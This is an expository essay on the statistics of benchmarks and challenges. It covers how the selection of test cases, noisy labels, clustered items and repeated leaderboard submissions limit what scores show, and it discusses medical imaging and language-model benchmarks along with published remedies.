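Meng uses the 2016 election as an example. A large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between being a Trump voter and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400.

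Researchers cannot estimate the correlation from the test data alone, because every case there has the same value of *R*. They can calculate it afterwards if they learn the true figure, for example from election results. *Big data, big problems* (2021) describes a similar calculation for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination, using official records as the true figure. For a benchmark, someone would have to label a random sample, which is the expense the organisers were trying to avoid.

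### From hand-picked cases to a conclusion

Researchers can infer almost nothing about average accuracy from a non-random sample unless they assume something about how it was selected. A model that gets 84% of the 10,000 questions right could have an accuracy anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8% on the full million, because the other 990,000 questions, like scanner C, are untested.

Researchers can estimate a range for a model's accuracy in the population from a non-random sample if they make a modest assumption about how questions were selected. Suppose they assume that questions the model gets right were between half and twice as likely to enter the benchmark as those it gets wrong. The odds of a right answer in the benchmark are 84 to 16, or 5.25, so the odds in the population lie between half and twice that. This puts accuracy between 72% and 91%. The range is wide, and its width depends on a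 judgement that others can dispute. Meng suggests something similar for polls, using correlations from past elections as a guide to plausible values. Researchers who have outside information about the population can also correct the sample, for instance by combining it with a proper survey, as *Sampling techniques for big data analysis in finite population inference* (2018) does.

A ranking can generalise under a weaker assumption than a score. Suppose that, on a test of 10,000 questions, only the first of two models is right on 700 and only the second is right on 300, so the first leads by 4 percentage points. Questions on which the models agree don't affect this lead, so strongly favouring questions that both find easy would inflate their scores without changing their order. The second model is better on the wider problem only if the organisers included questions that only the first gets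 right at more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times the rate of questions that only the second gets right. That much favouritism may be hard to believe if nobody consulted either model while choosing the questions.

Mendrik and Aylward's rule is therefore too strong as a general statement. It holds for ordinary confidence intervals and for the claim that a problem is solved, because both depend on a random draw or something equivalent. Researchers can still produce an estimate or a ranking from hand-picked cases, but they have to state what they assume about the selection, and readers need to know enough about it to judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

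### How organisers choose in practice

Readers of medical imaging challenges often don't know enough about the cases to judge how far a score generalises. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 249 challenges, comprising 458 tasks, held from 2018 to 2023. Two observers checked each challenge's public documents, and a third settled their disagreements. The documents omitted the criteria for selecting cases in 49% of the tasks, the type of scanner or other device in 43%, and any description of the patients in 41%. Some of this information may exist in documents that the observers could not find, but a reader of the results would not have found it either.

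The typical task had 102 test cases, and the typical segmentation task had 72, whereas about 20 was usual around 2015. Even if the cases were drawn at random, a score that marks each of 102 cases right or wrong still has a margin of error of about 7 points. The typical task also took its data from a single medical centre and two devices.

About 70% of tasks used data from the United States, 16% from China and 13% from Germany. South America contributed to 1.3% and Africa to 1.0%. North America appeared about 16 times as often as its share of the world's population would suggest, and Africa about a tenth as often. Whether this is a fault depends on the target population. Scans from one American hospital may be a good basis for a claim about that hospital, and most challenges were not designed to represent the world. But a title such as "brain tumour segmentation" does not limit the claim to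 one hospital.

The mix of imaging techniques in challenges also differs from clinical practice. Reinke and colleagues compared how often challenges and American health systems use MRI, CT and ultrasound. Among these three, MRI appeared 4.4 times as often in challenges as in practice, and ultrasound about a sixth as often. Brain images featured in 30% of all tasks, and Reinke and colleagues think this is probably because large open collections of brain scans already existed. If so, convenience has shaped which problems the field works on, as well as which cases each challenge includes.

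Random selection is also unusual among language-model benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else. The most common method, used in 55.2%, was what the paper calls targeted sampling, a form of purposive sampling in which benchmark designers define the range of possible tasks and pick items from it strategically. In 46.2%, designers filtered a larger collection by fixed rules, sometimes in combination with other methods. At least 27% used convenience sampling, and 12.3% used only that. These shares are approximate because the reviewers did not always classify a paper in the same way.

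Bean and colleagues give an example of how a convenient source of questions can mislead. Many mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American school competition. Students may not use calculators in it, so the questions have numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A language model's score on them is a poor guide to how it would do on similar problems with larger numbers, where it could make arithmetic mistakes. Adding more AIME questions would not fix this, because they would have the same easy numbers.

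Even when a benchmark draws passages at random from a database of scientific papers, its score supports a conclusion only about that database. Extending that conclusion to scientific writing in general requires an argument about how the database was compiled. For open-ended abilities such as reasoning, it is unclear what set of cases a benchmark could sample from.

### Why pick cases on purpose?

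Random samples are wasteful when the cases that matter are rare. If one scan in a thousand shows a particular tumour, a random sample of 100 scans has a 90% chance of containing none. The organisers would have to label about 50,000 scans to expect 50 with the tumour. If the hospital's records already identify those patients, the organisers can use stratified sampling and draw 50 scans at random from that group. Often the records don't identify them, and the only practical way to get examples is to ask specialists.

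Choosing test cases deliberately is also better than sampling them at random for finding out whether a system can fail. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on 300 random cases. Its true failure rate could still be 1%, since such a system would get through them without a mistake about 5% of the time. In a hospital that processes 100,000 scans a year, that rate would mean 1,000 errors. A radiologist who knows what confuses such systems might find a failure in an afternoon by picking likely cases. A single genuine failure refutes the claim that a system always works, however it was found.

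Mendrik and Aylward list several strategies from qualitative research for insight challenges. Extreme-case sampling uses cases with severe disease or bad image artefacts to see how far performance falls. Critical-case sampling picks clinically ambiguous cases where a mistake would matter most. Maximum-variation sampling picks a few cases that differ as much as possible, so that researchers can see which differences between scanners or patients affect the results. The MRBrainS organisers did something similar when they chose 15 scans with varying degrees of brain shrinkage and lesions. They probably learned more about shrinkage than they would have from 15 random scans, but they could not directly estimate how systems perform on a typical patient.

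### Cases that a system has already failed

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Google, takes the search for failures further. It consists of questions that are easy for people but that at least one language model has got wrong. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They then wrote close variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models got wrong. After human reviewers checked the questions, 544 remained, in 136 families of four.

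The best five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. To measure dependability, Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times running. This averaged 86% for the best five models and was 19% for the weakest. Misreading an image caused about 73% of all wrong answers.

These results show what purposive selection can do. They establish that the best current models still fail on questions most people find easy, and they suggest why. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, reasoned before answering, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. Extra reasoning therefore seems to help little when the model has misread the picture. The comparison uses the same model and the same questions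 at both levels of reasoning, so it doesn't depend on how common such questions are.

A model that gets 97% of these questions right probably gets fewer than 3% of simple questions wrong in everyday use, because the screening removed every question that all the panel models answered correctly each time. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the questions are not "a uniform sample of everyday queries".

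Screening can also distort comparisons between systems. For example, two systems might each answer 860 of 1,000 questions correctly, with both right on 800, both wrong on 80, and each alone right on another 60. If the organisers keep only the 140 questions that the first system fails, the first scores 0% and the second scores 43% (60 out of 140), although the two are equally accurate on the full pool. In terms of Meng's identity, selection has a strong negative correlation with the first system's results and a weaker negative one with the second's.

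Screening against both systems makes the comparison between them fair. The organisers keep the 200 questions that at least one system fails, and each system scores 30% on them. Suppose a third system is also right on 86% of the pool, but its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other two. It would score about 86% on the 200 questions and look almost three times as good. In reality, language models share many weaknesses, which would reduce this advantage without necessarily removing it.

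The make-up of the panel could affect rankings on *Humanity's First Exam*. The panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. None of them is among the 18 models in the main ranking, but some of their successors are. OpenAI's newer models took five of the top eight places. They may be better at these tasks, but if models from one company tend to share weak spots, the panel was less likely to reveal those of OpenAI's models. Google's models took the other three places even though Google had three models on the panel, so the make-up of the panel can't be the whole explanation.

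Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after data collection ended, and that models did about equally well on the original questions and the variants. Because of the timing, none of those 16 was on the panels whose mistakes decided which questions to keep. But answers from models in the evaluation still influenced the final set, because the researchers used them to audit for faulty questions and to choose which variant to drop from each family. They dropped the variant with the highest pass rate unless the audit had flagged another. The similar scores on originals and variants are not strong evidence either, because both kinds of question were screened for model failures.

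Some questions in a benchmark built from models' wrong answers are there only because a model was unlucky. If a model has the same 90% chance of answering every question correctly and attempts each one four times, it will get 34% of the questions wrong at least once. Organisers who keep those questions will think they have found ones the model finds hard, but it will get 90% of them right on new attempts. Repeating the screening with fresh attempts would remove many of the questions included by chance.

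The human results on *Humanity's First Exam* show the same problem in reverse. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate questions, and their answers were right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four had solved, and others that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. On the 136 that remained, the same people's answers were right 90.8% of the time. Removing bad questions probably explains some of the increase, but some is automatic, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the questions and to measure human accuracy. Four new people would probably do a little worse on those 136 questions.

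An older benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*, applied an even stricter screen. Its 2,500 specialist questions, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, were meant to be harder than the tests that models had already mastered. According to Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed any question that an AI system answered correctly during testing. The screening therefore partly caused the low scores of the systems used in it, so those scores could not show how much academic knowledge the systems lacked. The scores of later systems are more informative, and they have risen a long way. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools.

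Organisers can recover part of the lost information by counting the questions they discard. Suppose they draw 5,000 simple questions at random from a larger collection, test a panel of models on them, and discard the 4,500 that every model answers correctly on every attempt. A panel model that gets 60% of the remaining 500 right on fresh attempts would get about 96% of the original 5,000 right. To estimate this figure for a model outside the panel, the organisers would also have to test it on a random sample of the discarded questions.

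## Does adding more test data make a result more general?

Adding test cases reduces sampling error but not bias in how the organisers chose them. When new cases repeat old ones, sampling error falls more slowly than the square-root rule implies. If the cases share a fault in their labels or scoring, adding more gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Interview researchers described a similar limit decades ago and called it saturation.

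### When new interviews bring no new themes

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the term "saturation" in 1967 as a rule for when to stop collecting data. A researcher studying how patients cope with a diagnosis, for example, can stop once further interviews add nothing to the ideas being developed. In a passage quoted by Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017) in *Saturation in qualitative research*, Glaser and Strauss add that the researcher should go out of the way to find groups that differ as much as possible before stopping.

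Saunders and colleagues found that later authors use "saturation" in four ways. Some mean that the theory is fully worked out, some that no new themes are appearing, and some that the data contain enough examples of themes chosen in advance. The fourth meaning, data saturation, is that new data repeat what earlier data contained. This is the closest to the usage in benchmarking, and it does not include any requirement to seek out different groups.

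Two results in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) show why that omission matters. In 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, researchers identified 114 themes, 70% of them in the first six interviews and 92% in the first twelve. In a study at four sites in different cultures, fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each site, but finding the themes that cut across sites took 20 to 40. An interviewer who stayed at one site would have stopped hearing new themes without learning which ones the sites shared.

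Researchers disagree about whether anyone can tell when saturation has been reached. Saunders and colleagues point out that a claim of saturation is a prediction about further interviews, based on those already held, and that the only way to test it is to hold more. They suggest treating saturation as a matter of degree. *Life is different now*, a New Zealand study of people caring for someone with an eating disorder, reports a more basic objection from Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who helped to define the study's method of analysis. They argue that the decision to stop depends on how the researcher interprets the data and is not a property of the data. Rahimi and Khatooni (2024) reviewed 33 articles and books on saturation and also concluded that it is subjective and depends on context.

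Guest and colleagues try to make judgements of saturation easier for others to check. The researcher counts the themes in the first four to six interviews, then the new themes in the next two or three. If the new themes number no more than 5% of the original count, the researcher can report saturation at that threshold. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives*, a study of Australian care homes, used this method. The first interview with a family carer produced 22 new codes, the labels from which researchers build themes, and the fifth produced none. This is good evidence about carers like those five but weak evidence about carers elsewhere.

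### Faults that extra cases share

Mendrik and Aylward brought the term into challenge design and widened it. In their definition, data saturation covers any insufficiency in the data, the metrics or the reference labels that limits what a challenge can show even as the number of cases grows. The images may be too coarse to show the difference between two diseases. The metric may capture only part of what makes an outline good, or the experts may label inconsistently. (Benchmark saturation is something else: Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use it for benchmarks on which the best systems score too close to the ceiling to tell apart, and found it in nearly half of the 60 they studied.)

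This definition combines two problems. Organisers need different cases when the existing ones are redundant, but better labels or a better metric when they are faulty.

Mendrik and Aylward illustrate the second problem with a simulation. They invented two patient populations that differ on a single measurement, each modelled as a mixture of three bell curves. A simple classifier labels anyone above a threshold as ill, and they set the threshold so that it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy people in the training data. On the full populations, such a classifier can detect 93% of the ill. They ran 200 trials, each with 200 training cases and 200 test cases, and used the spread of the results to calculate the smallest difference between two classifiers that a challenge could reliably detect.

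With clean data, 200 cases were enough to detect a difference of 0.04. When 2% of the training cases had the wrong label (four in 200), detecting the same difference took about 500 cases. With 2% noise added to the training cases, it took more than 700. The effect is probably so large because the threshold depends on the few healthy people with the highest measurements, so a handful of ill people labelled as healthy is enough to move it.

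The simulation shows that noisy data are less useful than clean data, so an organiser choosing between 200 careful labels and 400 careless ones may do better with the 200. It doesn't test redundancy, because every simulated patient is drawn independently. It also doesn't show that noise sets a hard limit, since enough extra cases made up for it in this example.

Adding more test data does not remove the error caused by wrong labels if the new labels are wrong at the same rate. Suppose that 5% of the reference labels in the scanner example are wrong, at random, and that a system is truly right on 86% of scans. It gets credit for a right answer when the label is right and for a wrong answer when the label is wrong, so its expected score is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.05, or 82.4%. With a million scans, it would still score almost exactly 82.4%, and a flawless system would score about 95%. A true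 lead of 4 points over another system would appear as 3.6.

Faults of this kind can survive careful checking. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software tasks in which a language model must fix a reported problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and automatic tests decide whether the fix works. Three engineers reviewed every task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. The audit found serious faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. In one, the tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentions that name. Adding more tasks built by the same process would presumably add more like this one. OpenAI has stopped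 reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

Sometimes the fault lies with whoever marks the answers. Many benchmarks of open-ended writing use a language model as the judge, and a judge may favour one system's style on every question. Asking more questions does not average that preference away. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much this matters, using 350,000 judgements in which nine judge models marked the answers of about 42 systems from 0 to 5. Write *S* for the variance in scores due to real differences between systems and *J* for the variance due to particular judges favouring particular systems. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences, and with one judge and an unlimited number of questions it approaches

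$$\frac{S}{S + J}$$

On MT-Bench, a popular benchmark of this kind, the limit was 0.60, so *J* was two-thirds as large as *S*. The conventional minimum is 0.8. On three of the four question sets, adding a second judge to a 30-question test improved reliability more than using unlimited questions with one judge.

The limit depends on the method. When Anand kept only the six current judge models, three of the four sets passed 0.8 and MT-Bench fell just short. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of marking each one separately, the limit rose to 0.986. In these comparisons, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but organisers can cancel out this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

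### How much is a similar case worth?

The calculation is different when test cases are redundant. Suppose the 100 test scans come from 20 patients, with five scans each. If a system misreads one scan of a patient with unusual anatomy, it will probably misread the other four, so the organisers learn less from those five results than they would from results from five different people. The patient is the source of the cases here, but in other benchmarks the source might be a hospital, a passage of text that several questions refer to, or a software project.

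The intraclass correlation, written *ρ*, measures how alike the results from one source are. It is the share of the total variance in results that lies between sources:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between sources}}{\text{variance between sources} + \text{variance within sources}}$$

If *ρ* is 0, two scans of the same patient are no more alike than scans of two different patients. If *ρ* is 1, a system gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, so extra scans of that patient add no information.

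Let each result have variance *σ*², and let each source supply *m* cases. The variance of the sum of *m* results is the sum of their variances, *mσ*², plus a covariance of *ρσ*² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of their average:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of a score. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. With five scans per patient and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 100 scans are only as informative as about 33 independent ones. The margin of error on the score grows from 6.8 points to 11.8.

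Further scans of the same 20 patients would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of sources divided by *ρ*, which here is 40. A single source can never count as more than 1/*ρ* independent cases. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which language models judged each item ten times and the ten judgements counted as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

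A small *ρ* can still matter when each source supplies many cases. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulates a program that sorts texts into categories, with a *ρ* of about 0.1 between texts by the same author. With 30 texts from each of 20 authors, the design effect is 3.9, so the 600 texts give about as much information as 154 independent ones. Having few sources also makes it hard to estimate how much they differ, so Anglin recommends widening the interval further. In the simulation with 20 authors, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.0% of the time when they used only the design effect, and 94.7% of the time with the further correction.

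Miller compared standard errors with and without an allowance for grouped questions on three language benchmarks, and the difference varied widely. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points with the allowance and 0.44 without it, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The allowance raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but by a factor of only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

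Whether to adjust error bars for grouped data depends on the claim. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that economists should decide based on how the data were sampled or how the experiment was designed, not just on whether results within a group are correlated. Anglin makes a similar point about texts. If a program will only process texts by the authors in the test, it can learn their quirks without harm, but if it will process texts by new authors, the error bars have to account for the sampling of authors. Similarly, a hospital that owns scanners A and B and will never buy another can treat them as fixed. For a claim about scanners in general, a test on 100 scans from A and B has an effective sample size closer to two than to 100.

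### A hundred problems from ten templates

Benchmark designers sometimes create redundancy on purpose. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could solve school mathematics problems or had just memorised GSM8K, a popular test. They turned 100 of its questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with blanks, then filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions. They found that most of the 25 models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and took this as a sign that the models were not truly reasoning.

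But the 5,000 questions come from only 100 templates. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and used an analysis that gives each template its own difficulty level and resamples whole templates. When tested individually, only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after adjusting for this, only four of those eight changes remained significant. Some models probably did get worse, but the evidence is much weaker than 5,000 independent questions would provide.

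Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of this redundancy. Qiu had a small mathematics model attempt each problem 64 times, using problems from the 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic and two harder versions of it. Qiu then repeatedly drew test sets of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same but changing the number of templates, and recorded how much the score varied from draw to draw. Templates explained about three-quarters of the variance in the model's success (*ρ* = 0.74).

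| 100 problems drawn as | Worth in independent problems | Standard deviation of the score | 95% intervals that contained the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 variant | 100 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates × 2 variants | 57 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates × 5 variants | 25 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates × 10 variants | 13 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The second column applies the design effect to Qiu's estimate of *ρ*. The intervals in the last column are ordinary ones that treat all 100 problems as independent. They stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the real spread more than tripled. With ten templates, they therefore missed the true value about half the time. Someone comparing two versions of a model on such a test could see a 10-point gap due only to chance.

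Writing more variants of each template would add little precision to the ten-template test. Unlimited variants of ten templates would be equivalent to 10/0.74, or 13.5, independent problems, and ten variants of each are already equivalent to 13. With a fixed number of templates, doubling the variants from five to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The design effect underestimates the contrast between the first and last rows. It implies that the standard deviation should be 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but Qiu measured a ratio of about 3.5. The discrepancy arises because the 100-template test used much of the available supply. In the data Qiu set aside for checking, each draw took 40 of 85 ordinary templates and 30 of the 40 hardest. Two such draws share many templates, so their scores vary less than they would with an unlimited supply. Statisticians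 correct for this by multiplying the variance between sources by 1 − *t*/*T*, where *t* is the number of sources drawn and *T* the number available. With this correction, estimates based on 15 of the original questions predicted a median ratio of 3.49 over 20 ways of splitting the questions, against a median of 3.52 measured on the others. Single predictions were off by up to 16%.

The correction is right for predicting how the score will vary around the average for that particular pool of templates, but not for claims about school mathematics in general. Even using every template in the pool gives no information about templates that were never written. Qiu therefore advises widening the interval by the plain factor of 2.8 when the ten templates come from a larger pool. In Qiu's checks, this brought the share of intervals containing the true value back up to 93%. Bootstrapping the ten templates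 reached only 85%, since the method is as risky with ten templates as with ten scans.

Qiu tested only one model on GSM-Symbolic, and *ρ* depends on the model as well as the benchmark. A model that solved nearly every variant of every template would have little variance of any kind.

### Why software tasks behaved differently

On SWE-bench Verified the same calculation gives a much smaller penalty. Qiu used the published results of 129 systems on the 500 tasks and treated the 12 software projects as sources. For the typical system, only 3.4% of the variance lay between projects. The score on 40 tasks drawn at random had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, which rose to 9.0 when all 40 came from two projects. Forty tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Two bugs in the same project can be as different as two bugs in different projects, while two variants of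 a template need the same steps with different numbers.

Picking five tasks from each of eight projects gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than picking 40 tasks at random. Only ten projects had at least five tasks, so picking eight of them was close to stratified sampling.

Qiu also tested whether the public results of earlier systems help in planning a new evaluation. Using ten systems picked at random, Qiu predicted the penalty for the typical remaining system to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The penalty varied considerably between systems, so such a prediction can guide planning but cannot replace a calculation from the new system's own results.

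These figures describe differences among the benchmark's 12 projects, and anyone generalising to other projects has a sample of only 12. If the projects were equally large, the design effect for the full benchmark would be about 2.4, and the 500 tasks would give about as much information as 210 independent ones. Only three projects have 40 tasks or more, and this imbalance lowers the effective number of tasks further. Results on 12 Python projects also can't show how the same systems would do on another programming language.

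Qiu also warns against reading too much into the design effect when it fits the data well. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems with no record of shared sources, so Qiu sorted them by subject and difficulty level into 35 groups. When each test set consisted of all the problems in 12 of the groups, the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.14 times as large as with a fixed mix of groups. The measured ratio was 2.87, and widening the intervals accordingly raised the share that contained the true value from 58% to 95%.

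The scores varied because some test sets had more hard problems than others, though the result could be mistaken for evidence that problems in a group are near-copies of one another. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, ordinary intervals contained the true value 99% of the time. The formula will fit whenever some grouping of the cases explains part of the variance, whatever the reason. If the reason is difficulty, organisers can keep the problems they have and stratify to hold the mix constant, but they need new sources if the reason is shared sources.

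### Trying a batch from somewhere new

Organisers can find out which kind of data they lack by collecting two small batches, one from their existing sources and one from a source they have never used, and measuring the change in performance with each. Guest and colleagues used a similar method, but counted new themes instead.

Suppose a system scores 86% on 400 scans from scanners A and B. The organisers then label 100 more scans from the same two machines and 100 from another hospital, and the system gets 85 of the first group right and 72 of the second. The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which scans were selected. More scans from A and B would make the 86% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the other hospital's figure.

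Comparing the two batches directly is better than watching the running score, because the average over a growing test set stabilises whether or not the new cases differ from the earlier ones. Adding the second batch to the original 400 scans lowers the score only from 86% to 83.2%, and adding the same batch to 4,000 scans would have lowered it by about a third of a point.

If the scores on both batches differ noticeably from the original score, the original test was probably too small, or something has changed since, such as how radiologists label the scans. The score on the batch from the other hospital may also differ because of how its scans were labelled, so the same radiologists should read both batches if possible. If both scores stay close to the original, the result has passed a test it could have failed. The test is harder if the organisers follow Glaser and Strauss and choose a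 hospital as different from the others as possible.

Test data from one new hospital is a sample of only one hospital, so it gives little evidence of how a system will perform at others. Qiu's estimates of *ρ* on GSM-Symbolic were much less dependable with six source questions than with 15 or more. A small sample can also miss a problem that affects only some hospitals. If a system fails at one hospital in ten, a random sample of five will include none where it fails 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the organisers would need 29 hospitals.

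## Does repeated use of the same test data inflate scores?

A new batch of scans gives an unbiased score only until a team uses that score to change its system. After that, the system may score higher on those scans than it would on new ones. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and the difference between the two scores is the adaptivity gap. In the worst case the gap is very large, because a competitor can get close to 100% without learning anything about the problem. In most competitions where researchers have measured the gap, it has been small.

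### How to score 71% by tossing coins

Suppose a challenge has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a competitor submits 1,000 lists of answers, each produced by tossing a coin. Each list has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will be about 3.2 standard errors above the average, at about 55%, but the same list would be expected to score 50% on new cases.

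In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a way to get a much higher score from the same lists. The competitor keeps every list that scored above half, about 500 of them, and answers each case by their majority vote. These lists average about 51.3% because only the lucky ones were kept. On average, about 256 of the 500 votes are right on each case instead of 250, and the number typically varies by about 11 from case to case. The majority is therefore right on about 71% of the cases, even though every vote was a coin flip.

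| Coin-tossed lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote of lists above half | Either one on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

If the organisers publish exact scores, 1,000 submissions even give a competitor enough information to score 100% on a test of 1,000 yes/no cases. The competitor first answers "yes" to everything, then changes one answer at a time and sees whether the score goes up or down. After 999 changes, only one answer is unknown, and the competitor can work it out from the first score, which shows how many answers are "yes".

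Blum and Hardt simulated the voting method on 12,000 cases, of which 4,000 counted towards the leaderboard, the public table of scores. The competitor didn't need to know which cases counted. The vote did far better than chance on those 4,000 but scored about 50% on the other 8,000.

An honest team can inflate its score by accident. If it tries many small changes and keeps only those that raise its score on the same test data, part of the improvement will be due to chance.

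### Systems fixed in advance and systems that adapt

The best coin-tossed list and the majority vote differ in when the competitor made them. All the lists existed before any of them had a score. For *k* systems fixed in advance and *n* independent test cases, a standard bound limits the chance that any of the scores is off by more than *ε*:

$$\Pr(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

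The bound comes from limiting the chance of a large error for one system and adding up that chance over all *k*. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *ε* gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error is 4.3 points for one system, 7.3 points for a thousand and 9.4 points for a million. It depends on the number of systems only through a logarithm, so testing a thousand times as many systems adds only two or three points.

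The competitor built the majority vote after seeing the scores, so this bound doesn't cover it. When each system can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), so test data could become useless once the number of submissions reaches the number of cases. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) apply this to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Researchers usually report scores on the same 50,000 images, and have used the dataset in tens of thousands of papers, many of them the result of an automated search through a huge number of designs. If the worst case were typical, ImageNet scores would have become meaningless years ago.

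### Telling competitors less

The usual defences are to limit how often teams may submit and to round the scores. Kaggle, the most widely used competition platform, does both, but in 2015 it rounded to five decimal places, which is much too fine to stop the voting method. Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a mechanism that updates a team's published score only if the new score clearly beats the team's previous best.

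In the version they recommend, the margin is one standard error of the difference between the two systems on the same cases. Suppose a team's best system is right on 86% of 1,000 scans, and a new version is right where the old one was wrong, or the reverse, on 5% of them. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the team sees its new score only if it is at least 86.8%.

This undermines the voting method, which needs to know which lists scored slightly above half. In a series of 1,000 random scores, only seven or eight on average set a new record, and fewer do so by a clear margin. All the other submissions get the same uninformative reply. Blum and Hardt proved that the error on a team's best score is then at most proportional to the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, however the team uses the feedback. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, because no practical algorithm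 can accurately score every one in a very long series of adapted systems.

The Ladder did little harm to honest competitors in the one real contest Blum and Hardt tried it on. They replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, and the ranking hardly changed. On both versions of the leaderboard, only a few teams in the top ten moved, by one or two places. This is weak evidence that the Ladder is needed, because there was little overfitting in that contest to begin with.

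The Ladder can fail when test data are scarce. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 cases, split about equally into training, leaderboard and final test data, with 1,000 measurements per case that were unrelated to the outcome. Their simulated attacker submitted 1,000 models, each using one measurement, and noted which one caused the last jump on the leaderboard. The attacker kept that measurement, tried adding each of the others to it, and repeated this for ten rounds. The leaderboard error fell to about 0.4, while the true error stayed at about 1, the same as always guessing the average. The attack takes almost 10,000 submissions, so a daily limit would stop it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest publishing the average score over bootstrap samples of the test cases instead of the score itself, which makes small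 jumps harder to exploit.

Another remedy is the reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. In its best-known form, a program compares a system's score on the training data with its score on the hidden test data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test cases. Otherwise, it returns the test score plus random noise. According to Arora and Zhang, mechanisms of this family reduce the worst-case growth of the error from the square root of the number of systems to the fourth root. Ignoring constants, a test set that could evaluate 100 adapted systems could then evaluate 10,000 with the same worst-case error.

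If organisers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 points to each score in the coin example, the majority vote would reach only about 60% instead of 71%. But honest teams would also see scores that were typically off by 3 points, more than most of the improvements they are trying to detect.

### What happened on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions provide a natural experiment. The organisers split the test data into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Competitors get no feedback from the private part until the end. If the split is random, the difference between a system's public and private scores estimates its adaptivity gap, though chance also affects the difference.

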